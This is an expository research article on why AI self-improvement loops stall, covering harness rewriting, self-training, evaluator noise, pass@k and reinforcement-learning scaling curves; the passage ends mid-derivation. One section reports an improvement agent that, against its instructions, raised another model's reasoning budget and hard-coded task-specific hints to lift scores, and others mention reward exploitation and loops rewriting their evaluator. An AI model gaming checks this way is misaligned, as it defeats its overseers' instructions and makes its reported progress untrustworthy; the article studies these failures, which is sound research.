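# Why Self-Improvement Loops Stall: Telling Apart Limits of Compute, Reward and Self-Description

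## Self-improvement loops and the explanations for why they stall

A self-improvement loop is a repeated process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, as scored by an evaluator. In each round, the system proposes a change, the evaluator scores it, and the loop keeps or discards it. The next round starts from whatever was kept. Such loops train language models, rewrite the software around them and carry out parts of AI research. In many loops, the score rises for a few rounds and then plateaus, meaning that it stops rising by more than the noise. The usual explanations are too little compute (processor time), a reward that no longer tracks improvement, and a limit on how well a system can describe itself.

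In 1965, long before any system could try it, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than itself, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on "seed AI", from 2001 and 2007, narrowed the idea to systems that raise their own capacity to improve rather than their score on some task. Language models made such loops practical. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, recount that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, levelled off after a few iterations. Huang and colleagues then found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Both findings concern models of that period. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media only in 2026, according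 to *RSI Is the New AGI*, after the AI company Anthropic reported on its own engineering productivity.

### One loop in three versions

Every self-improvement loop has the same five parts. An improver proposes changes to a target, which may include the improver itself. An evaluator scores each change, and compute limits how many changes the loop can try. The fifth part is outside information, which is any data, feedback or correction that the system did not generate itself.

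The simplest self-improvement loop trains a model on its own scored answers. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, built one that runs on a single graphics card. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, is given two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and writes a short program to perform it. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. An interpreter runs the program and checks that its output exactly matches further examples the model has not seen, which makes the interpreter a verifier, an evaluator that accepts only correct results. The loop discards the wrong programs and trains the next model on the right ones, and that model then attempts new tasks. Across four independent training runs, the share of tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On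 a harder set of tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

"Solved within eight attempts" is a case of a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout solves a problem, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts does. If rollouts succeed independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p = 0.05 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. A benchmark averages pass@k over problems with different values of p, and training can raise that average at one k while lowering it at another. Suppose a model starts with p = 0.05 on each of two problems, and training raises p to 0.9 on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@8 rises from 34% to 50%, while average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

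Strozzi measured a milder case of the same crossing. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks and the starting model solved 46.0%. With 64 attempts, the starting model was ahead, 68.0% to 61.5%. Training had made rare solutions common without extending the set of problems the model could solve, which Strozzi calls amplification, as opposed to compounding. The result comes from one small model trained for two rounds. The exact verifier can only reinforce programs that the model already finds, so a loop that encourages exploration might behave differently.

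An agent can also improve while its weights stay fixed, by rewriting its harness, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a minimal harness and runs the model on tasks with automatic checks. The system groups failed runs by the check that failed and the behaviour that caused the failure. The same model, working under its current harness, then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system tests each edit on two task sets, only one of which supplies transcripts for the proposals. It keeps an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither, then merges the edits it keeps. If it keeps none, the harness stays the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the pass rate of one of the three models tested rose from 15.1% to 36.0%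 on the set that supplied transcripts, and from 23.8% to 38.1% on the other. Scores on that second set also help decide which edits are kept, so the 38.1% is not a fully independent measure of improvement.

The largest self-improvement loop is AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small version of this loop that the company runs with each model release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged roughly 52-fold in April 2026.

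In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents run a much slower loop, with four rounds of post-training on a model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage that turns a general language model into a more useful one. In each round, eight coding agents started from the same human-checked code. One reran the baseline to gauge the noise, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training recipe. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

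| Part | Strozzi's self-trained model | *Self-Harness* | *A-Evolve-Training* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improver | The model's own rollouts and a fixed training recipe | The fixed model under its current harness | Coding agents and an agent that plans the search |
| Target | The model's weights | The harness | A training recipe and the model it produces |
| Evaluator | An exact interpreter | Automatic checks on two task sets | An internal development score and a public leaderboard |
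| Compute | One 24 GB graphics card | Benchmark runs for every proposed edit | GPU clusters over several weeks |
| Outside information | Generated tasks and right-or-wrong verdicts | Benchmark tasks and check results | Human-checked code and leaderboard scores |

These systems differ a good deal in how much the improver and the target overlap. In *Self-Harness*, improving the harness also changes the conditions under which the model proposes its next edit. In *A-Evolve-Training*, only the search plan and a log of findings pass from round to round, and the trained model does not become one of the agents. Some harness loops deliberately separate the two roles. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a small or specialised agent needs an external coding model to edit its harness.

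At the large AI companies, the same cycle includes people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who design improvements, build evaluations, test ideas at scale and merge the successful ones into a core training run, with agents doing a growing share of the work. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this whole research system as the loop and includes a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research it produces. A plateau shorter than that delay is therefore weak evidence of a stall.

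### Bounded and open-ended improvement

None of the three experimental loops can rewrite the test used for its final score. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the way it improves, and there is no fixed external standard.

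Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. In 393 papers the system improves its behaviour in deployment, which includes rewriting its harness; in 340 it improves the model's policy through training; in 318 it improves the evaluator; and in 139 it improves the research process. The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Validation falls to a person who reviews each change, a person who audits a loop driven by automatic scores, or no person at all. Nearly all the papers study bounded loops with human auditing. Few study a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, where Chen and colleagues see the highest stakes. The counts give only a rough picture of research activity, because the search queries favoured recent work and a single annotator classified the papers.

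A plateau means different things in bounded and open-ended loops. A bounded loop should level off at some point, so slow gains near the best score its evaluator allows are expected. Open-ended improvement is supposed to go further. *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay from Interconnects, lists three assumptions behind that idea: the loop is closed, each generation of models yields bigger gains than the last, and no friction builds up along the way. The essay predicts that friction will break all three and that progress will look closer to linear.

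A target can keep improving for a long time without meeting that standard. In *Self-WSP* (2026), language models edit their own weights. The best models the process selected improved with further rounds, but the model never became better at editing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates changes that merely persist from changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. It calls only the second kind "recursive development".

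### Four explanations for a plateau

The shape of a self-improvement loop's performance curve does not identify why the loop stalled. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learns from its own rewrites of formal proofs. Most of the gain came within two or three rounds, and the paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that the model had already learned the common, high-yield patterns. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested two standard self-training methods over five rounds on medical questions. Accuracy rose and then fell, perhaps because the models overfitted to easy examples. A method that collected harder examples kept accuracy rising, though the gains shrank. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work on long self-play runs, in which a model sets its own problems. That work attributes a plateau to a problem generator that had learned to exploit its reward.

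We can compare these explanations once each predicts the result of an experiment. Let S be the quality at which a loop stops improving, measured by a test that the loop does not optimise. S depends on the compute, the evaluator, the outside information and the system's description of itself. Each explanation predicts that changing one particular factor, with the others held fixed, will raise S.

According to the compute explanation, a loop stalls because it runs too few rollouts, training steps or tests to find and confirm useful changes that the improver could make. The loop is still below its ceiling, the score it would approach with unlimited compute and everything else unchanged, so more compute should restart improvement. OpenAI names compute as a gating factor for its research and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. However, the technical overview *Self-Improvement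 of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-evolution loops plateau even with sufficient training compute, below the level models reach by learning from external labels.

If the reward is at fault, optimisation continues in the wrong direction because the evaluator's score no longer tracks real quality. The evaluator favours changes that do not help, penalises changes that do, or no longer separates good candidates from bad. A more faithful evaluator should then restart progress with the same compute. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem partway through their four rounds. Candidates raised the internal development score to between 0.93 and 0.94 while the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The planning agent then began to request changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. The internal score never flattened, which is why S needs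 a separate test. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a post-training loop, raises the possibility of a less visible fault, in which the capability may still have room to improve but the measurement in use no longer provides information about it.

The self-description explanation is that a loop stalls when the remaining improvements lie in parts of the system that it cannot represent well enough to change. To change a part of itself deliberately, whether code, weights or behaviour, a system needs a usable representation of that part. If so, giving the improver a fuller and more accurate description that it can act on should restart the loop. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue for a view of this kind by analogy with John von Neumann's complexity threshold, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. They propose introspection, the capacity to simulate and evaluate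 one's own operation, as a candidate requirement for complete autonomous self-improvement. Many improvements don't require a self-description, however. Strozzi's model improved for two rounds without an explicit one, so this explanation can only cover improvements that sampling and selection miss.

The usual three-way choice omits a fourth explanation, lack of outside information. A loop may have learned everything it can from its starting model, its tasks and its evaluator's verdicts. If so, new data, feedback or corrections from outside should restart it with the same compute. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* gives an information-theoretic argument that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) gives a plainer example from 123 rounds in which agents developed skills for a robot. The proposing agents reported dozens of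 times that they lacked the layout of the robot's actuators, the parts that move it, which better scoring of their proposals would not have supplied.

Several explanations can hold at once, as they did for the robot loop. For much of the run, its evaluator assumed the arm could reach anywhere within a sphere around its base, a crude model that could be exploited. The system also lacked its actuator layout, and fixing either problem would not have fixed the other. If two faults are each enough to block progress, fixing only one does not restore it, so a failed intervention does not refute the explanation behind it. The categories also overlap, since an evaluator built from human labels brings in outside information, and the actuator layout is a fact about the system's own body that had to come from outside.

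Even when the evaluator is exact, the cause of a stall can be disputed. With 64 attempts, Strozzi's starting model wrote a program that fit the visible examples on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but wrote one that also fit the hidden examples on only 68.0%. Strozzi interprets the 11-point gap as one that no amount of selection or self-training on this model can close. But 64 attempts can't establish this, because more attempts might find some of the missing programs. Too little compute and a lack of outside information both remain possible explanations for the gap.

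A "structural" limit can be mathematical or a limit of present designs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a mathematical one. If programs may run without bound and proposals may refer to the procedure that judges them, no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. More compute does not change that result, though a time limit on evaluation and a finite number of proposals restore the guarantee for the bounded score. Anthropic describes a limit of present designs in a scenario it considers unlikely, where good research judgement might not come from more compute and data, and progress might have to wait for an architecture that replaces the Transformer, the basis of current frontier models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang build on Stephen Kleene's theorem about programs that can obtain their own code, but they present their claim that current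 language models fall below the threshold as an architectural assessment, which the theorem alone does not imply. A new architecture could remove a design limit, so anyone who calls a plateau structural has to say which kind they mean.

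## Checking that the loop has really stalled

A score can stay flat while the system is still improving, because of the test or the rule that decides which changes to keep. This possibility is worth ruling out first, because checking a measurement usually takes less work than changing the compute, the evaluator or the system's information.

### Why every bounded score flattens

Most evaluators report a score with a maximum, such as the share of tasks solved. Write V₀ for the present score on a scale from 0 to 1, and gₜ for the gain in round t. If the loop never keeps a change that lowers the score, then after T rounds

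V₀ + g₁ + … + g_T ≤ 1, and therefore g₁ + … + g_T ≤ 1 − V₀

If the score is capped at 1, a loop at 0.80 can gain at most 0.20 more in total. At most 20 later rounds can therefore gain a full percentage point each, even if the loop runs for a thousand. Gains on any bounded score must eventually shrink towards zero, whatever the improver is doing.

A loop that halves its error rate every round can look as if it is stalling. If its score starts at 0.80, it rises to 0.90, 0.95 and then 0.975, so the gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5. On a test of 100 tasks, the difference between two independent scores near 0.95 has a standard error of about three points. The last gain is smaller than that, so the loop would already seem to have reached a plateau.

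*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) applies this argument to coding agents whose model stays frozen while the harness changes. It assumes that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of results the agent can reach, but that for given weights W, no harness the model could build will exceed some quality V*(W). Gains over the starting quality V₀ then add up to at most V*(W) − V₀, so the loop must level off at or below V*(W). Only new weights or a new architecture can raise that limit.

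The proof is a few lines long and relies mainly on the second assumption. The result does not give the value of V*(W), which may be far above the present score. A better harness can let the same model solve tasks it could not solve before. In one example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests from one another and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it check patches that it could not check before. A plateau under one harness is therefore weak evidence about the model's ceiling. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that an automatic loop raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 over several iterations without changing the model. We can't tell from that score alone whether the agent solved new kinds of task or solved the old ones more reliably.

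The measurements by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show how easily a test set-up can produce a plateau. They gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, with five runs per issue. The average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. This is the predicted shape, but the set-up could have produced it without any ceiling, because solved issues add zeros to the average and the unsolved ones are harder. The loop also stopped working on an issue once it passed, so nobody knows what later rounds would have done. A simpler measure, the share of rounds that brought an improvement, made the stronger model look worse because the software filled the unused rounds of a solved issue with perfect scores and counted each one as a failure to improve.

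Their scoring program had a larger fault at first. It rejected patches already known to be correct on 23 of 50 tasks, so a loop that produced exactly those patches would have levelled off at 54%. They fixed the two shared causes and rebuilt the task set before the experiment.

They also looked for the slowdown in everyday programming. In most of the AI-assisted sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next. Sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same kind of decline, so the limits of a frozen model are not needed to explain a slowdown of this shape. To tell an ordinary slowdown from one caused by the model's limits, they propose, but have not run, an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds abilities to the harness one at a time: running tests, searching code, then writing and keeping tools. Every round would run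 on the same tasks, including those already passed. If a richer harness raised the level at which pass@k flattens, it would have brought new tasks within reach.

### How an acceptance rule can stop a loop

Noise can also stall a loop directly, by making it throw away good changes. Henry Pan, writing as megadragon9 in *Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem* (2026), describes more than 1,000 harness experiments over roughly six weeks. An "improvement agent" rewrote the harness, and a second model, such as GPT-OSS 120B, used it to attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pan told the agent not to write task-specific logic or change the second model's reasoning budget. After two and a half hours, the agent had raised the reasoning effort from low to medium and hard-coded hints for particular tasks, including the date ranges that one of them needed. Such changes can raise a score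 without improving the harness on new tasks.

Pan used three versions of the rule for accepting a candidate. The first accepted any harness that solved more tasks than the baseline, so a candidate could gain two tasks, lose one and still be accepted. To prevent this, the second version required a candidate to solve every task the baseline solved and at least one more.

The second rule was sensitive to noise. In one streak, the loop rejected 217 candidates because each had failed a task that the baseline had solved. Pan thinks that some of those regressions were probably real and that others were noise. Suppose the baseline has solved five tasks, each of which it solves 80% of the time. A change with no effect solves all five again with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the rule rejects two in three harmless changes. With ten such tasks, it rejects nine in ten. The rule is just as likely to reject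 a useful change that solves a new task without affecting the old ones, so the loop can stall while its improver is still finding improvements.

The third version had to deal with this noise, and Pan's later experiments used 12 to 14 tasks with repeated runs, up from four or five tasks at the start. Even then, small counts can mislead. Suppose a candidate succeeds in all three of its runs, against a baseline of three successes in six. If the change made no difference, the six successes could have fallen anywhere among the nine runs, and the chance that all three of the candidate's runs would be among them is

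C(6,3) / C(9,3) = 20/84 ≈ 24%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. That is easily luck. Against a baseline of three successes in 19, the same calculation gives 20/1,540, or 1.3%, which would be fair evidence from a single planned comparison. A loop makes many comparisons, however. If it tested 217 useless candidates in this way, it could expect up to about three results this good by chance.

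More baseline runs would not make the first comparison reliable. If the baseline's true success rate is one half, a candidate that is no better has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row, however precisely that rate is measured. The candidate would need five straight successes to bring the chance below 5%.

Pan concluded that continuous self-improvement is "mostly an experiment-systems problem", in which the hard part is deciding which changes can safely build on one another. The 217 rejections are not evidence that the agent's self-description was inadequate, because the second rule would have rejected many good proposals even if that description had been perfect.

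### What a pass rate can hide

Even a precise score does not show what has changed. A loop may find the same solutions faster, solve tasks it could not solve before, or become more reliable on some tasks while its answers become less varied.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates faster search from wider reach in a setting small enough to count every possible solution. The setting has no language model. Each program is a tree of AND, OR and XOR operators, and the task is to change the operators until the program matches a target truth table. One search procedure tries candidates in a fixed order. The other follows the same order but skips any candidate that contradicts a counterexample the verifier has already returned. Lu ran the two side by side 36,864 times. On programs with eight inputs and seven editable operators, both reached all 2,187 possible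 targets, but the first needed an average of 1,094 verifier calls and the second needed 10.42.

The guided procedure never needed more than 35 calls in any run. With a budget of 35 calls, it solves every target, while the blind procedure solves 35 of the 2,187, or 1.6%. A benchmark with that budget would show a rise from 1.6% to 100%, even though the blind procedure could solve all the same targets with more calls.

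The procedure needed wider permissions to reach more targets. Under the old permissions, it could edit only the four operators next to the inputs, which left 81 reachable targets, and the operator at the top of the tree stayed an AND. One new target outputs 1 when every input in the first half is 1, or when every input in the second half is 1. It therefore requires an output of 1 when the first half is all ones and the second half is all zeros. All three operators output 0 when given only zeros, so the second half of the tree outputs 0, and the AND at the top makes the whole program output 0. No amount of search under the old permissions can therefore reach this target. The wider permissions also create more candidates to search through, so under a tight budget the pass rate may not rise even though more targets are reachable.

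Lu counts only verifier calls. The guided procedure still inspects its candidates one at a time, so it saves less total computation than the drop from 1,094 suggests. In a real code repository, nobody can list the reachable solutions, and pass@k at a large k is a practical but incomplete substitute.

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, used that substitute to examine the third possibility. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a set of problems, then trained each for several rounds on its own answers. Pass@1 generally rose on tests of common sense, mathematics and programming, then flattened or dipped after four or five rounds. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, they collected the test problems that the first fine-tuned version had failed but a later version solved. When they let the first version try each of these problems again up to 64 times,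 it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that training had mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

This evidence is weak on the common-sense test, a multiple-choice benchmark with five options per question, because random guessing finds the right option within 16 attempts 97% of the time. The mathematics and programming results are stronger evidence, and they agree with what Strozzi found using an exact verifier.

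Over the rounds, both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This matters because the model's answers are the training data for the next round. Wu and colleagues also trained on grade-school problems and tested on harder algebra. Two of the three training methods reduced accuracy there, while the third raised it overall but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. They use the term "self-improvement reversal" for a rise in the headline score alongside a decline in broader abilities. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer training methods may preserve more variety.

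### Lost learning signals and exhausted tasks

In a loop that trains a model, a flat reward can mean that the tasks have become too easy or that they are still too hard. Many such loops use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of N rollouts for each problem and compares them with one another. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives the quantity that drives learning, the advantage of rollout i:

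Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rollouts succeed, or all fail, every rᵢ equals μ and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a unanimous group is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight rollouts, this is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is either 0.05 or 0.95. As training raises p towards the top of that range, the learning signal fades and the reward flattens, much as it does when the problems are too hard.

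Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends logging the all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, and gives two cases where the reward alone was a poor guide. One run earned exactly zero for 156 steps on a task beyond the model's reach, and more patience would not have helped. A 32-billion-parameter model showed zero reward on 70% of its steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run, but it was learning steadily from the groups with mixed results. In Verma's runs, the reward also trailed the model's real ability by some 50 to 100 steps, so a shorter flat stretch says little. Combined with a score on held-out problems, the logs separate most of these cases:

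| Training reward | Groups of rollouts | Held-out score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Mostly all correct | Flat | The training tasks are exhausted |
| Flat | Mostly all wrong | Flat | The tasks are too hard to give a signal |
| Flat | Mostly all wrong | Rising | The model is learning from the few mixed groups |
| Flat | Often mixed | Flat | Possibly a delay, so wait before judging |
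| Rising | Any | Falling | The reward is at fault |

Groups of rollouts with mixed rewards do not guarantee useful learning. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software and gave partial credit for activity such as running commands and producing edits. The rewards varied and the run stayed stable, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model did not get better at fixing bugs.

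A model may still have something to learn from a problem even when every solution in a sampled group is correct. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes sampling eight new rollouts for each remaining problem every ten training steps and setting aside the problems where all eight are correct. If the model still fails a problem one time in ten, all eight rollouts will be correct 43% of the time, and the problem will be set aside. The paper also tries putting two deliberately wrong solutions into each all-correct group, so that the training method again has a difference in reward to use.

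### A checklist before looking for a cause

1. Repeat the runs. Choose the smallest gain Δ that would matter, and estimate σ, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same system. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two versions needs about 15.7σ²/Δ² runs. With σ at five percentage points, as in Verma's experiments, that means 16 runs for a five-point gain and about 100 for a two-point gain. With three runs of each version, the uncertainty is at least eight points either way, so "no significant improvement" is compatible with a stall and with rapid progress. Anyone who claims a plateau should show that the data exclude a gain worth having.

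2. Keep a set of held-out tasks that the loop uses neither for proposals nor for acceptance, and make it large enough. At a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on a small set of about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. Test the scoring program as well, by giving it solutions already known to be correct.

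3. Move to a harder test when the score is near its maximum. Verma compared a trained model at 90.5% with its starting version at 89.5% on 200 grade-school mathematics questions, and the difference was a third of its standard error. A test that the present system passes about half the time leaves more room to see a change. Sample the starting system many times on the same tasks too, to find out whether the loop has reached anything new.

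4. Log every proposal, including duplicates, together with the reason for each rejection, and rerun a random sample of the rejected candidates. In a training loop, also record how many groups of rollouts are all correct and how many are all wrong on the real task, leaving out any partial credit. Then submit the unchanged baseline as if it were a new candidate, several times over, with any requirement to improve switched off. If the acceptance rule usually rejects it for regressions, the same rule is probably rejecting good changes too.

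## Testing for a shortage of compute in a training or search loop

If the plateau remains after those checks, the direct test for a shortage of compute is to give the loop more and see whether the score rises again. But a loop can use compute in several ways, and it may have enough for one and too little for another. A training loop can take more steps (updates of the model's weights) or sample more rollouts for each task. It can also start from a larger model or one with more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A search loop, such as one that edits a program and keeps the edits that help, can try more candidates.

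| Kind of compute | How to test for a shortage | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Continue the run with the same settings | Long runs can become unstable |
| Rollouts per task | Raise the number while holding total compute fixed | Batch size and learning rate |
| Model size | Run the same recipe on a larger model | The data the larger model learned from |
| Pretraining | Start from a later checkpoint of the same pretraining run | Outside information, because the later checkpoint has seen more data |
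| Search trials | Let the same improver test more candidates | Published ideas that the improver can copy |

A loop that gains nothing from more steps may still be short of rollouts or pretraining, so anyone who rules out a shortage of compute has to say which kind of compute they mean.

### How far a run is from its ceiling

For training steps, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve that estimates where a run will end from its earlier scores:

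R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the average score on held-out problems. R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. B and C_mid affect how fast the score approaches A, but not the value of A itself.

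Rearranging the formula gives the compute that a run needs to make a fraction f of its total gain:

C = C_mid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/B)

The study's main recipe, ScaleRL, had fitted values of B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. It makes 90% of its gain in about 8,000 GPU-hours and 99% in about 28,000, so more steps after that would add almost nothing. A run that looks flat at 1,000 GPU-hours still has most of its gain ahead of it.

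Two runs can look the same early and still end far apart. Suppose both start at 20% and have B = 2. Run 1 has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours. Run 2 has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 4,243 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| 1,500 | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| 3,000 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 70.8% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 79.9% |

Far below C_mid, the gain is roughly (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B. Run 2's A − R₀ is twice as large as Run 1's, but its C_mid is larger by a factor of √2, and with B = 2 these differences cancel. At 1,500 GPU-hours the runs are less than a point apart, and nobody could tell from the scores that one will level off 30 points below the other.

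A run that ends up better can look worse at first. Khatri and colleagues compared batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update. According to their fitted curves, the small-batch run had made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made only 37%. But the large-batch run had the higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.610.

### Why a ceiling belongs to a recipe

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems and sampled 16 rollouts for each after every 100 training steps. They fitted the curve to the first part of a run and checked it against the rest. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the score rises too fast there for the curve to match. In the longest run, the fit to the first 50,000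 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score followed the predicted curve closely up to 100,000.

Changes to the recipe moved the fitted ceiling by very different amounts:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, in an early recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens rather than 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 rollouts rather than 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
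| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| 8, 24 or 32 rollouts per problem rather than 16, in batches of the same size | 0.610 | 0.585 to 0.595 |

Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on each ceiling, so the gains of 0.035 are larger than that margin, but not by much. The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also made a large difference in the early recipe. Other choices, including how to average the loss over rollouts and how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed the speed.

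Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the ceiling depends on the order of the training data and the scheme for running generation and training in parallel. In their abstract, they say that both choices barely affect it. But they later attribute a higher ceiling to dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time and, in an appendix, to the parallel scheme.

The arithmetic fix addressed a mismatch between two programs, one that generates the rollouts and one that computes the weight updates. Because of rounding, they give slightly different probabilities to the same word. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small mismatches distort what the model learns. Calculating the last layer in 32-bit precision in both programs removed much of the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before the fix, a researcher could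 have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of what this model could learn from these problems, although rounding error was responsible for part of that limit.

A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to the training recipe it was fitted on, including the model, tasks, loss function, batch size and number format. It predicts the results of training longer with that recipe, but it can't show that the model has reached its limit, let alone that self-improvement has.

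The importance of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. After combining their best choices, Khatri and colleagues returned each one in turn to its original setting and trained every variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, even without the 32-bit fix, but the fix still helped on the larger Scout model. Finding that a setting caused a plateau in one loop is therefore weak evidence about another, so the test has to use the loop that stalled.

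A run can also flatten because training has become unstable. The early recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. More steps would have made this worse. Khatri and colleagues recommend logging the share of cut-off rollouts, which stayed below 5% for most of their stable runs on the smaller model.

### More steps or more rollouts

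*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of compute more directly. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stalled after 3,000 steps of training with ProRL, a method for very long reinforcement-learning runs. Training then continued in two ways on the same 64 GPUs. One run kept ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem, and the other, BroRL, used 512.

| Continuation | Extra steps | Rollouts generated | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
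|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 per problem | 225 | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 per problem | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 per problem | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per problem | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After 98 hours of training with 512 rollouts per problem, the BroRL model beat the ProRL model, which had trained for 134 hours with 16 rollouts per problem, on all three scores. Both runs generated a similar total number of rollouts, but BroRL used them in 107 updates and ProRL in 535. BroRL took less time because larger groups use the GPUs more efficiently.

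BroRL's average advantage was small, at a third of a percentage point on more than 10,000 test problems after about 140 hours of training for each run. A statistical test found this very unlikely to be chance, but the test accounts only for variation among the problems, so it can't show how much the difference would vary if Liu and colleagues repeated both training runs.

The proposed explanation is that an update can make correct answers less likely if they were not in the sample. The update raises the probabilities of correct answers in the sample and lowers those of wrong ones. Answers outside the sample earn no reward, and their probabilities change only as a side effect, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. If the sampled answers were good on balance, the unsampled answers become less likely, including any that are correct.

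Liu and colleagues derive the change in Q, the total probability of a correct answer, after one small update. In shortened form:

ΔQ = (η / N) × [G + S × (Q·U⁻ − (1 − Q)·U⁺)]

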